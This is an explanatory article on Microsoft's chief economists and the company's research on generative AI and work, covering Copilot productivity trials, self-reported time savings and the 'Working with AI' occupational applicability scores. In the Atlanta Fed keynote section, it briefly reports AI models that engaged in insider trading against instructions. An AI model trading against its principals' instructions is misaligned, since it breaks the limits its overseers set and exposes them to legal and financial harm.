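# Microsoft's chief economists and its research on generative AI and work

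## Who are Microsoft's chief economists, and what do they do?

Microsoft is an American software company whose products include Windows, Office, the Azure cloud computing service and the Copilot AI assistants. It has had a chief economist since 2007. The first was Susan Athey, who worked as a consultant. Preston McAfee held the post from 2014 to 2018, and Michael Schwarz holds it now. By May 2026 the company also had a Chief AI Economist, Frank Nagle. Since 2023 Microsoft's economists and computer scientists have published many studies of how generative AI, which produces text, code or images, changes people's work. Microsoft sells the products that many of these studies test, so it matters who does the research and which part of the company they work for.

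### Why a software company employs economists

Many large companies have a chief economist, usually a macroeconomist who forecasts things like inflation and growth. Technology firms mostly want microeconomists, who study individual markets and how people and firms behave in them. McAfee drew this contrast in a Microsoft interview, *Why AI, Hollywood and the Human Supply Chain are on the Mind*. He said about half of his team's work was pricing and related activities, such as estimating demand for Surface computers or Azure and working out how competitors would react.

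Another reason is that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, auctions advertising space beside its search results, and the auction's rules affect both what advertisers pay and how they bid. One rule sets the reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept. Another sets what the winner pays. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays only the runner-up's bid, which gives some protection against mistakes. McAfee told Price (2018), in the Richmond Fed magazine interview *R. Preston McAfee*, about a bidder in another auction who accidentally typed three extra zeroes. Under a second-price rule, that mistake would ruin the bidder only if someone else made a similar one.

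The economists also forecast demand for Azure so that Microsoft does not run out of capacity. They work on the company's marketplaces for apps and games, and help its lawyers fight antitrust cases.

### Susan Athey, Preston McAfee and Michael Schwarz

Athey, an economist now at Stanford, became Microsoft's consulting chief economist in 2007, the year she won the John Bates Clark Medal for the best American economist under 40. She held the position for six years, according to her Stanford Graduate School of Business biography, *Susan Athey*. Her work focused on online advertising, according to the World Economic Forum's *Susan Athey*, and she founded Microsoft's Empirical Economics group. Competition Policy International's *Ex-Microsoft Economist Joins DOJ Antitrust Team* says she consulted for Microsoft for almost a decade in all and helped with its long antitrust campaign against Google.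 Because of that work, people at the Justice Department expected her to stay out of its Google cases when she became its top antitrust economist in 2022.

Athey helped to choose McAfee, and Microsoft (2014) announced his hiring from Google on 2 June 2014. Rama reported in *Microsoft Hires Former Google Exec as Chief Economist* that a company spokesperson described him as the first full-time chief economist; consultants had previously held the role. McAfee had been a professor at Caltech and the University of Texas and chief economist of Yahoo, and in the 1990s he helped to design the first US government auctions of radio spectrum. At Microsoft he reported to Harry Shum, the executive vice president for technology and research, and worked closely with the chief financial officer, Amy Hood. His job covered business models, marketplaces for advertising and apps, government relations and an economic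 strategy for the company.

The clearest example of his team's work is a method for pricing Surface computers. Microsoft discounts them before the school year and in December, when demand is high anyway, so sales figures alone don show how much of the increase came from the discount. McAfee's team adapted a technique from academic economics called double machine learning. The team trained one model to predict Microsoft's past prices from competitors' prices, news stories and other data, then looked for cases where the real price differed from the prediction. If the model predicts $1,110 and Microsoft charged $1,000, the $110 gap works like a small experiment. A second model uses many such gaps to estimate how demand responds to price. McAfee told Price that this had worked "astoundingly well". The same problem of separating cause from correlation comes up in the studies of Copilot.

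McAfee left in February 2018 and is now a distinguished scientist at Google. Schwarz's start date is less well documented. *Michael Schwarz*, an entry in The Org's online directory of company staff, gives December 2017, which would mean the two overlapped briefly. Schwarz still holds the post, and Microsoft lists him as corporate vice president and chief economist. He taught at Harvard, then ran Yahoo's economics research unit, where he worked out reserve prices for search advertising. He then spent six years at Google, ending as chief economist of its cloud business. He has a master's degree in physics and a doctorate from Stanford, but no undergraduate degree.

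His Office of the Chief Economist is a team of economists and data scientists. Microsoft's *Michael Schwarz* lists the team's three main tasks as demand forecasting, product pricing and discounting, and market design, and does not include research on jobs among them. The office also works on antitrust and zero-carbon energy, helps the sales staff with governments and the largest customers, and has a say in hiring and evaluating economists elsewhere in the company.

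### What McAfee and Schwarz said about AI and work

McAfee's views on AI and work date from before generative AI. In the company interview, he said that firms assign people to tasks largely by "dumb luck", and that AI would help them do it better. His model was the film industry, where a producer assembles actors, writers and crew for one project and then the group breaks up. He expected technology, legal, consulting and finance firms to adopt this model first. He also argued that Microsoft was well placed to sell firms this way of working, since it owns LinkedIn and Active Directory, its system for managing employees' accounts.

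McAfee said that the first steam engines made a few people very rich and left most no better off, and that a middle class came only with the assembly line, when factories paid people for skills. On this view, AI's effect on workers depends on whether it gives them more or fewer chances to acquire skills. McAfee was hopeful that it would give them more, but he gave no evidence. After leaving Microsoft, he talked to Price mainly about competition. He expected AI to set off a wave of mergers lasting a decade or more, and thought regulators would need ways to simulate companies' pricing algorithms to detect collusion.

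Schwarz's best-known early remarks come from a World Economic Forum panel on 3 May 2023. Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft's chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be 'used by bad actors'* that Schwarz expected spammers and people trying to manipulate elections to do real damage with AI. He proposed regulating AI only after real harm appears, and only if a cost-benefit test shows that a rule would prevent more harm than good. The obvious weakness of this approach is that it starts only after someone has been hurt. Schwarz also said people were "paranoid" about AI replacing them at work and "shouldn't be too worried". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, had just left Google and was saying that the risk to jobs was real.

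### The Atlanta Fed keynote of May 2025

Schwarz gave a much fuller account two years later at a conference on financial markets, and the transcript is the Atlanta Fed's *Monday Evening Keynote* (2025). He began by saying that he had worked on pricing and business models before generative AI. Then his team started to measure how AI affects productivity, using laboratory and field experiments as well as telemetry, the automatic records of how people use software.

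Schwarz said the gains are real but vary enormously. For software engineers, his team's studies found productivity increases ranging from just over 10 percent to more than 50 percent. He attributed the range to differences in circumstances, not to measurement error. The effects for office workers are much smaller. People who adopted Copilot spent about 2 percent less time reading email, mainly because it summarizes long threads, and Schwarz thought this saving alone could probably pay for the product. That is plausible for some people. At the $30 a month he quoted, someone who reads email for ten hours a week would save around 50 minutes a month, so Copilot would pay for itself if an hour of that person's time costs about $35. For someone with half as much email, the figure would be about $70. Schwarz described the 2 percent figure as a comparison of people before and after they adopted Copilot,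 which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

Schwarz then argued that buying AI is not enough, just as buying running shoes does nothing for people who leave them in the cupboard. Among Copilot's first business customers, a significant share of employees used it perhaps once in the first two weeks. A company's gains therefore depend on its managers, its training and, above all, whether it redesigns its processes around the tool. He concluded that AI would reshuffle most industries, as the internet did, and that firms that start learning early would gain market share.

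He then turned to finance. Traders who use AI to react faster to news may make fortunes, but this does nothing for the wider economy. He thought the important effect was on risk. An owner with all their money in one company is reluctant to take chances that would be good for society, and selling shares to the public spreads that risk. Few small firms can do this because auditing and following a company are expensive. If AI makes this cheaper, smaller businesses could go public; his example was a landlord with 200 apartments. But AI also makes it easier for big companies to buy small ones and keep track of them. Schwarz did not know which effect would be stronger, but either way a larger share of the economy ends up in publicly traded companies.

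Most of the questions that followed were about timing and reliability. One was where AI stands in the 40 years that a new technology can take to transform an economy. Schwarz called the question ill-defined, because nobody in 1950 could have said when computers would reach their full impact, which kept growing. When asked how companies could speed up the process, he mentioned a study of Copilot for customer service agents in which most measures improved by a little over 10 percent. He also suggested that companies running their own experiments might benefit simply because the experiments train their staff.

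Schwarz was optimistic about reducing hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce. Researchers at Microsoft had asked a model the same question ten times, then had it pick the five best answers and merge them into one. Errors fell a good deal, but the method used ten times as much computing. An audience member asked twice what the original error rate had been. Schwarz replied that no such number exists, because it depends on which questions people ask. That is fair, but it also makes a claim of "fewer hallucinations" hard to check without a fixed set of questions.

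Several people asked about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Schwarz would let AI take over a task once it performs better and more safely than a better-than-average human. He wanted people to supervise AI where the stakes are high, and he named two problems already known in aviation. Pilots who rely on autopilot lose their skills, and people who monitor a system that almost never fails stop paying attention. He proposed drills like those in which airport security staff try to smuggle fake bombs past their colleagues. Asked about AI models that had engaged in insider trading against instructions, he said this was probably inadvertent, like a runner stepping on the grass rather than one taking drugs. He admitted that he had not expected the question, and he offered only the analogy in support.

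The most popular question of the evening was how Microsoft's own demand for labour was changing. Schwarz said that the service department had used AI to make significant savings and that some of its people had moved to other work. He added that there is usually a good use for the workers this frees, but "obviously not 100 percent of the time". He gave no numbers. He also did not forecast total employment at any point in the evening, so the keynote is much better evidence of what Microsoft's economists measure than of what will happen to jobs.

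### The Chief AI Economist and the three economics groups

Nagle's main job is to study the economy outside Microsoft, while Schwarz's is to help the company run its business. Nagle studies how AI changes firms, innovation, productivity and labour markets. His post is newer than Schwarz's. Microsoft doesn't say when it created the post, but it was using the title by late May 2026. Nagle works in the AI Economy Institute, which is part of the AI for Good Lab under Microsoft's chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres. He was previously a senior fellow of the institute and an adviser to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and he is still a research scientist at MIT.

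This work comes from three parts of Microsoft, though press reports tend to credit any of it simply to "Microsoft". The Office of the Chief Economist produces forecasts, prices and market designs, most of which stay inside the company, and runs experiments on Copilot. Economists and computer scientists at Microsoft Research, the company's research division, publish papers much as academics do. The AI Economy Institute, a think tank Microsoft launched in 2025, funds outside scholars' research and publishes reports on how AI use is spreading. The institute's work also "informs Microsoft's strategy and public policy engagement", according to Microsoft's *AI Economy Institute* (2025).

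The Office of the Chief Economist and Microsoft Research overlap. Microsoft's *Microeconomics* describes a single group with members from both. Sida Peng, Sonia Jaffe and Nora Dillon have all worked on Copilot studies, but Peng and Jaffe belong to the Office of the Chief Economist and Dillon belongs to Microsoft Research. A paper on Copilot may therefore have authors whose colleagues set Copilot's price.

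### Some basic terms

Economists who study AI and work usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a tool may do one task well and be useless for the next. Their standard source is O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks and work activities in each occupation. Exposure is how much AI could do or help with an occupation's work. It does not predict job loss, since an exposed worker may get more done. Automation means AI does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation means it helps the worker do it. In a randomized trial, researchers give a tool to randomly chosen people so that they can attribute later differences between those people and everyone else to the tool.

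Microsoft uses the name Copilot for many products. Three of them matter most for the research:

- GitHub Copilot, an assistant for writing software
- M365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, built into Word, Outlook, Teams and similar programs
- Bing Copilot, a free chatbot for consumers, since renamed Microsoft Copilot

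## Does Copilot make workers more productive?

Copilot makes people faster at some tasks. The gains are large in timed tests and smaller in ordinary work, and for office workers it is unclear whether the time saved leads to more or better output. Most of the evidence comes from randomized trials by Microsoft's own researchers, and nearly all of them tested tools that have since been replaced.

### Programmers

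Microsoft's first prominent result came from a 2022 experiment with GitHub Copilot. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. That group finished 55.8 percent faster. The estimate was imprecise because there were only 95 participants, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 21 to 89 percent. The task also suited Copilot, because a web server is a standard exercise that starts from an empty file, whereas programmers at work spend much of their time changing existing code.

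*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines workplace experiments involving 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Those who used it completed 26.08 percent more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent, and results varied by company. The number of completed tasks also doesn't reflect how big each task was or how well the developer did it.

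Two of this study's six authors, Sonia Jaffe and Sida Peng, work at Microsoft, and MIT Sloan reports that the companies, including Microsoft, designed and ran the experiments while the researchers analysed the data. Still, the random assignment makes the result much stronger evidence than a customer survey. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), by comparison, found that developers accept about 30 percent of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in their first three months. That figure covers only people who used the tool, and it doesn't measure whether they finished more work.

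In the three company experiments, less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which AI raised productivity by 14 to 15 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices.

AI may even slow experts down. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The sample was small, and the result applies to experts working on familiar code. In early 2026, METR reported that it had found signs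 of a speed-up in a follow-up study. It considered the new estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment.

Coding tools have also changed a lot since most of these trials. *Agentic Delegation* describes every earlier study in its field as a test of a "first-generation tool", one that completes code or answers questions. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can carry out a whole piece of work. The paper tracks them through 28 months of public code records, using the label Claude Code leaves on work it helped write. But it examines which programming languages developers work in, not how fast they finish a fixed task, so its results can't update the 26 percent figure. The effect of today's agents could be quite different.

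### Office tasks in the laboratory

Office work is harder to study than programming because it has no obvious unit of output. In *Selected Copilot Experiments*, a set of slides from the Office of the Chief Economist, Edelman (2024) asks how to measure whether AI helps a person write emails "better". Edelman's answer was laboratory experiments, in which everyone does the same task and researchers can grade the results.

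In the main experiment, 147 freelancers looked up information in files and emails, summarized a Teams meeting they had missed, and wrote a piece of content. Those with M365 Copilot were 29 percent faster overall, with no significant difference in accuracy. They were 63 percent faster at writing and 19 percent faster at summarizing the meeting. The slides mark which results are statistically significant but give no margins of error. Their title indicates that they cover a selection of the office's experiments.

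Another experiment shows that the benefit depends on the person and the task. Native Japanese speakers caught up on a meeting they had missed, then answered questions about it. Copilot raised their accuracy from 83.8 to 97.5 percent when the meeting was in English, but only from 94.8 to 96.8 percent when it was in Japanese, because they had understood nearly everything without help.

The gains are probably smaller over a working week than in laboratory studies, where researchers choose tasks that suit the tool and tell people to use it. At work, people have to find out where it helps, and they spend much of the week on other things. If Copilot halves the time for a task that takes up a tenth of someone's week, it saves 5 percent of the week. If they remember to use it only two times in five, it saves 2 percent.

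### The trial in 66 firms

The best evidence on ordinary office work comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received an M365 Copilot licence. The researchers followed everyone for six months through telemetry, which recorded how long people spent on email, in meetings and in Word, but not what they wrote or said.

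In the latest version of the paper, from November 2025, workers with a licence spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 12 percent. Time in meetings and work on documents did not change significantly. In the May 2025 version, the email saving was 1.3 hours with a standard error of 0.19, giving a range of roughly 0.9 to 1.7 hours. The 12 percent fall is much larger than the 2 percent Schwarz quoted in his Atlanta keynote, but his figure covered only reading email and did not come from a randomized trial.

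The researchers treated an email session as continuing as long as the person opened another message within 15 minutes, so short breaks can count as time spent on email. Workers with Copilot also grouped their email into fewer sessions, so part of the time saved may reflect a change in when they read it. The May version also reports that licence holders gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", which it defines as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without any Outlook activity. This is largely another measure of the same reduction in email time, and it doesn't show that people concentrated better.

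Many people with a Copilot licence barely used it. Over 90 percent tried it at least once, but the average person used it in only 41 percent of weeks. Average use ranged from 6.3 percent of weeks at one firm to 75 percent at another. Which firm a person worked for predicted their use far better than their industry or earlier work habits did, perhaps because some firms offered more training or encouragement. This fits Schwarz's argument that gains depend on managers, but the researchers had no data on training or management to test it.

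These firms were not typical. Microsoft's marketing team recruited them, they had wanted to adopt Copilot early, and their workers were heavy users of Office. Other companies could well use Copilot less.

### From everyone offered a licence to actual users

The 1.4 hours is an average over everyone who received a licence, including people who hardly used it. Economists call this the intent-to-treat effect, and it is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to buy licences for all its staff. Workers are more likely to ask how much time they would save if they used Copilot.

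Suppose a firm gives Copilot licences to 100 randomly chosen people, and they spend an average of one hour a week less on email than a similar group without licences. Together they save 100 hours a week. If only 40 of them use Copilot regularly, and those 40 account for the whole saving, each regular user saves an average of 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 hours a week.

The calculation assumes that the licence saves the other 60 people no time. If each of them uses Copilot now and then and saves half an hour, they account for 30 of the 100 hours. The regular users then save only 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75 hours each, and the first estimate was more than 40 percent too high. If some people in the comparison group get Copilot anyway, the calculation has to divide by the difference in use between the two groups. Even a correct answer applies only to people who use Copilot because they were given a licence. It doesn't show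 how much time reluctant colleagues would save if a manager made them use it.

This matters for the trial because the estimate for users has changed between versions of the study, while the average for all licence holders has barely changed. Microsoft's page for the study, which still carries the abstract of an earlier version, says users save 3 hours a week, or 25 percent. The May 2025 version puts the saving at 3.6 hours, or 31 percent, and counts people as users only if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. In November the figure was 2 hours, or 17 percent. Dividing the May average for all licence holders, 1.3 hours, by 3.6 implies that the licence turned about 36 percent of workers into users. The same calculation for November, 1.4 divided by 2, implies 70 percent, so the November figure must use a broader definition of a user. The May figure assumes that occasional users gained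 nothing. That looks doubtful, since nearly everyone with a licence tried Copilot at some point, so the May figure is probably too high.

Press coverage tended to use the larger number. ITPro reported that workers saved nearly three hours a week, but did not make clear in the same sentence that the average person with a licence saved about half that.

### Why email changed and meetings did not

People used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program, mainly to summarize meetings, yet they spent no less time in meetings. In the May version, licence holders spent about 5 minutes more a week in them, with a margin of error from roughly half a minute less to 10 minutes more, so any average reduction was tiny.

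Dillon and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that people do more of an activity when it becomes easier. If Copilot takes notes, a team may choose to do more of its brainstorming in meetings, which would cancel out any time saved. The other, which they favour, is that changing meetings requires coordination. Workers can change how they handle their own inboxes, but shortening a meeting requires everyone else to agree, and the typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot.

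The email results fit the second explanation. People with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before but spent less time doing it. But the researchers also compared workers with more and fewer colleagues who had Copilot, and found no significant difference in its effects. That comparison is a weak test, because even in the group with more such colleagues, only 37 percent of close coworkers had access on average. The coordination explanation is plausible, but a convincing test would involve giving Copilot to some whole teams and not to others.

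Results went in opposite directions at different firms. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same trial, as many firms had a significant fall in meeting time as a significant rise. Microsoft's own presentation of the trial highlights results at three individual firms, but it is easy to find an impressive result among dozens of firms.

The trial also doesn't show what people did with the time they saved. They did not finish significantly more documents. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, said on Microsoft Research's *Collaborators* podcast that saving half an hour is easy to see and measure but is only one component of AI's effect. His co-researcher Brendan Lucier added that people might spend the extra time on leisure or something else. Leaving work earlier would benefit them without changing their employer's output.

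### What users say they save

Most companies ask their staff how much time Copilot saves instead of running trials. Edelman's experiments show how unreliable the answers can be. The freelancers with Copilot believed it had saved them 36 minutes, but they were 12 minutes faster than the other group. Edelman also describes a test in which some of 149 novices had a Copilot for cybersecurity. Those novices thought it had saved them 38 minutes, but the measured saving was 5.

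The novices with Copilot were right that it had helped. They were 44 percent more accurate on multiple-choice questions than those without it, and their incident summaries scored much higher. They may have assumed the work was quicker because it felt easier. Self-reports are poor evidence of how much time a tool saves, though they are good evidence of whether people like it and want to keep it.

In Microsoft's survey of Copilot's earliest users, people reported saving an average of 14 minutes a day, or 1.2 hours a week. That is close to the 1.4-hour drop in email time measured in the trial, but the match may be a coincidence, because the survey asked about all their work and the trial figure covers only email.

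In a late 2024 trial, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants across several departments access to M365 Copilot, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If they overestimated as much as Edelman's freelancers did, the real figure would be about 9 minutes. Nobody knows whether they did, but the trial had no comparison group, so the 26-minute figure deserves little weight.

The Department for Business and Trade also looked for effects on productivity. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, the department issued 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, about 70 percent of them to volunteers and the rest at random to get a mix of roles and grades. It used diaries, interviews, observed exercises and usage data. Staff were largely satisfied, but the department found no evidence of productivity gains. Volunteers are usually keener than average, which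 should have helped Copilot. But a three-month pilot that relies heavily on diaries and interviews could easily miss a gain of a few percent. The result gives reason to doubt large effects on a department's output, but it is compatible with people spending an hour less on email.

### Critical thinking

Saving effort can also be harmful if people stop checking the results. The best-known evidence from Microsoft's researchers is a 2025 survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, in which 319 knowledge workers gave 936 examples of how they used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Respondents also said their effort had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it into their work.

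This survey has the same weakness as the surveys of time saved, since people may be no better at judging how hard they thought than how long they took. It also shows only a correlation, and people may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. The survey covered generative AI tools in general and did not test whether anyone's skills declined. It is a reason to run longer trials that measure the quality of people's work with and without AI. Microsoft's main Copilot trials were too short, or measured too little, to settle the question.

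### The New Future of Work reports

Microsoft gathers much of this research in an annual review, the New Future of Work report. Its researchers began the project in 2020 to study the pandemic's effects on work. The first report, in 2021, covered remote work, and the second covered the return to the office. The 2023 edition covered large language models, and the 2024 edition looked at their effects in real workplaces. The fifth edition, Butler, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), *New Future of Work Report 2025*, was still the latest in April 2026. New editions usually come out in December.

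Over 50 people wrote the 2025 edition, and all 11 editors work at Microsoft. The report covers outside research as well as the company's own. One of the editors, Sonia Jaffe, also co-wrote the main trials of programmers and office workers. This overlap gives the report expertise, but it also means Microsoft's researchers decide how prominently to feature their own studies.

In the introduction to the 2025 edition, Microsoft's chief scientist, Jaime Teevan, writes that the previous edition highlighted research showing "substantial gains in individual productivity". This edition concentrates on what Teevan calls collective productivity, or how teams and organizations can work better together. Teevan thinks AI can bridge gaps of time, distance and scale, "but only if built correctly". The shift in focus makes sense after the trial in 66 firms, in which people changed how they handled email but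 not how they met. The trial found little sign of better teamwork, which so far is mostly a goal.

The report also covers AI's uneven benefits and its effects on thinking and learning. On Microsoft Research's *Ideas* (2026) podcast, Jenna Butler, one of the lead editors, said the future of work is "not predetermined" and depends partly on how people choose to use the technology. Jake Hofman, who edited a section, said he does not want to live in a future where everyone simply adopts AI and does everything faster. Such comments are unusual from a company that sells Copilot licences, and they suggest that the authors have some freedom to discuss the drawbacks.

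Their method may still favour positive results. Butler said that the authors include a statement only where they have a researcher in the area, can make "a pretty bold claim" and are confident the data support it. This could exclude many studies that found no clear effect, because such studies rarely support a bold claim, though it is a sensible way to keep out weak claims. The wider initiative also has a partly commercial purpose. Microsoft describes it as an effort "to not just study work with AI" but to help the company build its future.

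## What does the "Working with AI" paper say about occupations?

The Copilot trials covered programmers and office workers, while "Working with AI" compares hundreds of occupations. For the paper, five Microsoft researchers looked at what people ask a chatbot to do, and then at which jobs involve the same activities. Interpreters, historians and writers ranked near the top, and roofers and dishwashers near the bottom. The ranking is not a list of jobs that AI would eliminate, though much of the press took it for one.

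### How the researchers matched conversations to jobs

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues analysed 200,000 anonymized conversations that people in the US had with Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. The conversations don't show what job someone has, and they usually don't show whether the person was working. For example, someone asking for a recipe may be a chef or a parent making dinner. The researchers therefore counted activities, reasoning that if AI can help anyone with an activity, it could also help people who do it for a living.

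"Working with AI" uses the 332 "intermediate work activities" in O*NET, such as preparing food or editing written material. A language model picked the activities that matched each conversation, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user is operating office equipment and the AI is providing technical support. In 40 percent of conversations, the user and the AI had no activity in common.

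"Working with AI" distinguishes jobs in which AI mostly helps from those in which it can do some of the work itself. Fast-food cooks are at the 83rd percentile of occupations on the user side, because people often ask for help with cooking, but at the 6th on the AI side, because a chatbot can't cook. Training and development managers are at the 45th percentile on the user side and the 88th on the AI side, because chatbots do a lot of explaining and coaching.

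Language models also judged each conversation for task completion and scope. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task. Scope is how much of an activity, across all occupations, the AI could do with the ability it showed in the conversation. For example, an AI that corrects two typos shows that it can do only a small part of what editors do. The researchers measure the share of conversations in which the model rated scope as moderate or higher.

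The researchers checked the completion rates against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across activities, the two measures had a correlation of 0.83 for user goals and 0.76 for AI actions. For single conversations the correlation was only 0.28, so the completion labels are much better for comparing activities than for judging any one conversation.

### How the score works

The AI applicability score leaves out any activity that makes up less than 0.05 percent of the chatbot's use. For each of the others, the researchers multiply the completion rate (c), the share of conversations with at least moderate scope (s) and the activity's weight in the occupation (w). They add up the results for each side and take the average:

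Score = ½ × (Σ c × s × w for user goals + Σ c × s × w for AI actions)

The weights come from O*NET surveys in which workers rate the importance of each task from 1 to 5 and say whether it is relevant to their job. The researchers raise 2 to the power of the importance rating, so a task rated 5 counts 16 times as much as an equally relevant task rated 1.

Take an invented occupation with three activities, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the third falls below the 0.05 percent threshold. With made-up rates for completion and scope, the calculation is:

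- User side: 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.3085
- AI side: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.2075
- Score: (0.3085 + 0.2075) ÷ 2 = 0.258

This does not mean that AI can do 26 percent of the job. The weights measure importance, not hours. A task counts as completed when the chatbot did what a member of the public asked, which may be much easier than what an employer needs. A scope of 0.5 means that AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in half of the conversations, not that it could do half the work. The user side also counts help with work that a person still does.

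The score also depends on how common an activity must be to count. If the third activity became just common enough to count as a user goal, with a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.4, the score would jump to 0.290, although neither the job nor the AI had changed. Tomlinson and colleagues show that almost no workers have half of their work covered if an activity needs 1 percent of all chatbot use to count, but almost all do if it needs only 0.01 percent. The order of the occupations changes much less, so the score is useful only for comparing occupations.

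### Which occupations score highest and lowest

In the latest version, from October 2026, interpreters and translators have the highest score, 0.49. Historians, writers, service sales representatives and programmers of computer-controlled machine tools come next. Customer service representatives rank seventh, but they matter far more to the economy than historians, because the US has nearly 2.9 million of them and only about 3,000 historians. Orderlies, pile driver operators and water treatment operators score zero, and roofers, maids and dishwashers score only slightly higher.

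An occupation's rank depends mainly on how much of its work consists of activities that people commonly use the chatbot for. Completion and scope make a big difference to the rank of only a few occupations. Graphic designers and animators would be in the top 3 percent if the score ignored completion and scope, but they fall to the middle because Copilot was bad at visual design in 2024. Image tools have improved since then, so these scores may be especially out of date.

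The paper's scores, which are based on how people used AI, largely agree with earlier predictions of what it could do. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had asked people to judge which tasks a language model could speed up by at least half, and the correlation between those predictions and the new scores is 0.73. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both rely on O*NET's descriptions of jobs.

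The scores are only weakly related to wages. In an earlier version of the paper, the correlation was 0.07, or 0.13 without the highest-paid occupations. Some earlier researchers had expected generative AI to affect well-paid occupations much more than others. The results differ partly because Tomlinson and colleagues weight occupations by the number of people in them, and many people work in sales and office jobs at fairly low pay.

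Scores also rose over the nine months of data, mainly because people used Copilot for more kinds of activity. This could reflect new users as well as people finding new uses, so it isn't clear evidence that the AI improved.

### What changed after July 2025

The July 2025 version, which made news, had a different subtitle, *Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI*. It listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest. Passenger attendants ranked third highest, which looks odd because much of their work is physical. They ranked so high because some O*NET activities are very broad. "Provide general assistance to others" covers both answering questions and physically helping people, so a chatbot that only answers questions got credit for both.

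To correct this, the researchers had GPT-5 label 18,796 O*NET tasks by whether they require touching or moving people or objects. They then removed the physical tasks from the weights on the AI side. If half of the first activity in the invented example were physical, its weight on the AI side would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the occupation's score would fall from 0.258 to 0.223. The user side stays the same because AI can still advise someone who does physical work.

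| Occupation | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Historians | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Writers and authors | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Passenger attendants | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Telephone operators | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Ticket agents and travel clerks | 0.41 | Not in top 40 |
| Hosts and hostesses | 0.37 | Not in top 40 |

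Eight occupations dropped out of the top 40. Their replacements include four kinds of university teacher, tax examiners and social workers. Only one occupation changed at the bottom of the ranking. The correction solves only part of the problem, because passenger attendants still rank 12th even though answering questions on a train is a different job from answering them in a chat window.

### How "applicability" became "at risk"

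Windows Central ran the headline *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025) and opened the article with "RIP for journalists". The 40 was only the number of occupations listed in the paper's table. Information Age reported that the study had left some workers worried that their occupation could be among the first that AI automates.

Kiran Tomlinson, the lead author, told Fortune that the study highlights where AI might change how people work, and does not show it replacing jobs. Gizmodo printed a similar statement and remarked that Microsoft would naturally want to play down the disruption its technology might cause. That's a fair point about the company, but the researchers had already warned in the paper against reading the scores as predictions of job loss. However, they made that misreading easier by calling the lowest-scoring occupations "least-impacted", which suggests that the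 highest-scoring ones would be impacted most.

The researchers replied at more length in August 2025, writing in Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated". They added that their method was unlikely to lead to firm conclusions on the question. If so, the method can't show that jobs are safe either.

"Working with AI" uses bank tellers as an example of how hard it is to predict a technology's effect on an occupation. Cash machines took over one of tellers' main tasks, but the number of tellers grew because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Since about 2010, however, US teller employment has fallen a long way as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. The example supports the paper's warning but isn't very reassuring, since it shows that an occupation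 can survive one technology for decades and then shrink because of the next.

### How reliable is the ranking?

Matching conversations to activities is difficult even for people. Kappa, a common measure of agreement between labels, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was about 0.40 between the language model and human labellers, and only 0.51 between the humans. Random mistakes mostly average out over 200,000 conversations, but systematic ones don't. If the model tends to label ordinary answers as providing information to customers, for example, every job that involves customers will score too high.

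The data also come from one consumer chatbot. Copilot was connected to the Bing search engine, which may explain why so many people used it to look things up. Users of Anthropic's Claude do much more programming and mathematics, so a ranking based on Claude could look different. An occupation can also score low because it is rare. If only a few thousand people do some specialized activity, it may never reach 0.05 percent of conversations, even if AI is good at it.

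The biggest problem with using the scores now is probably the age of the data. The conversations date from 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks, so the scores probably understate what AI can do today.

### Later work on M365 Copilot

A follow-up study, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), addresses whether people were working. Its co-authors include all five from the earlier paper. The study applies the same method to M365 Copilot Chat and estimates that 82 to 89 percent of the chat tool's use is for work.

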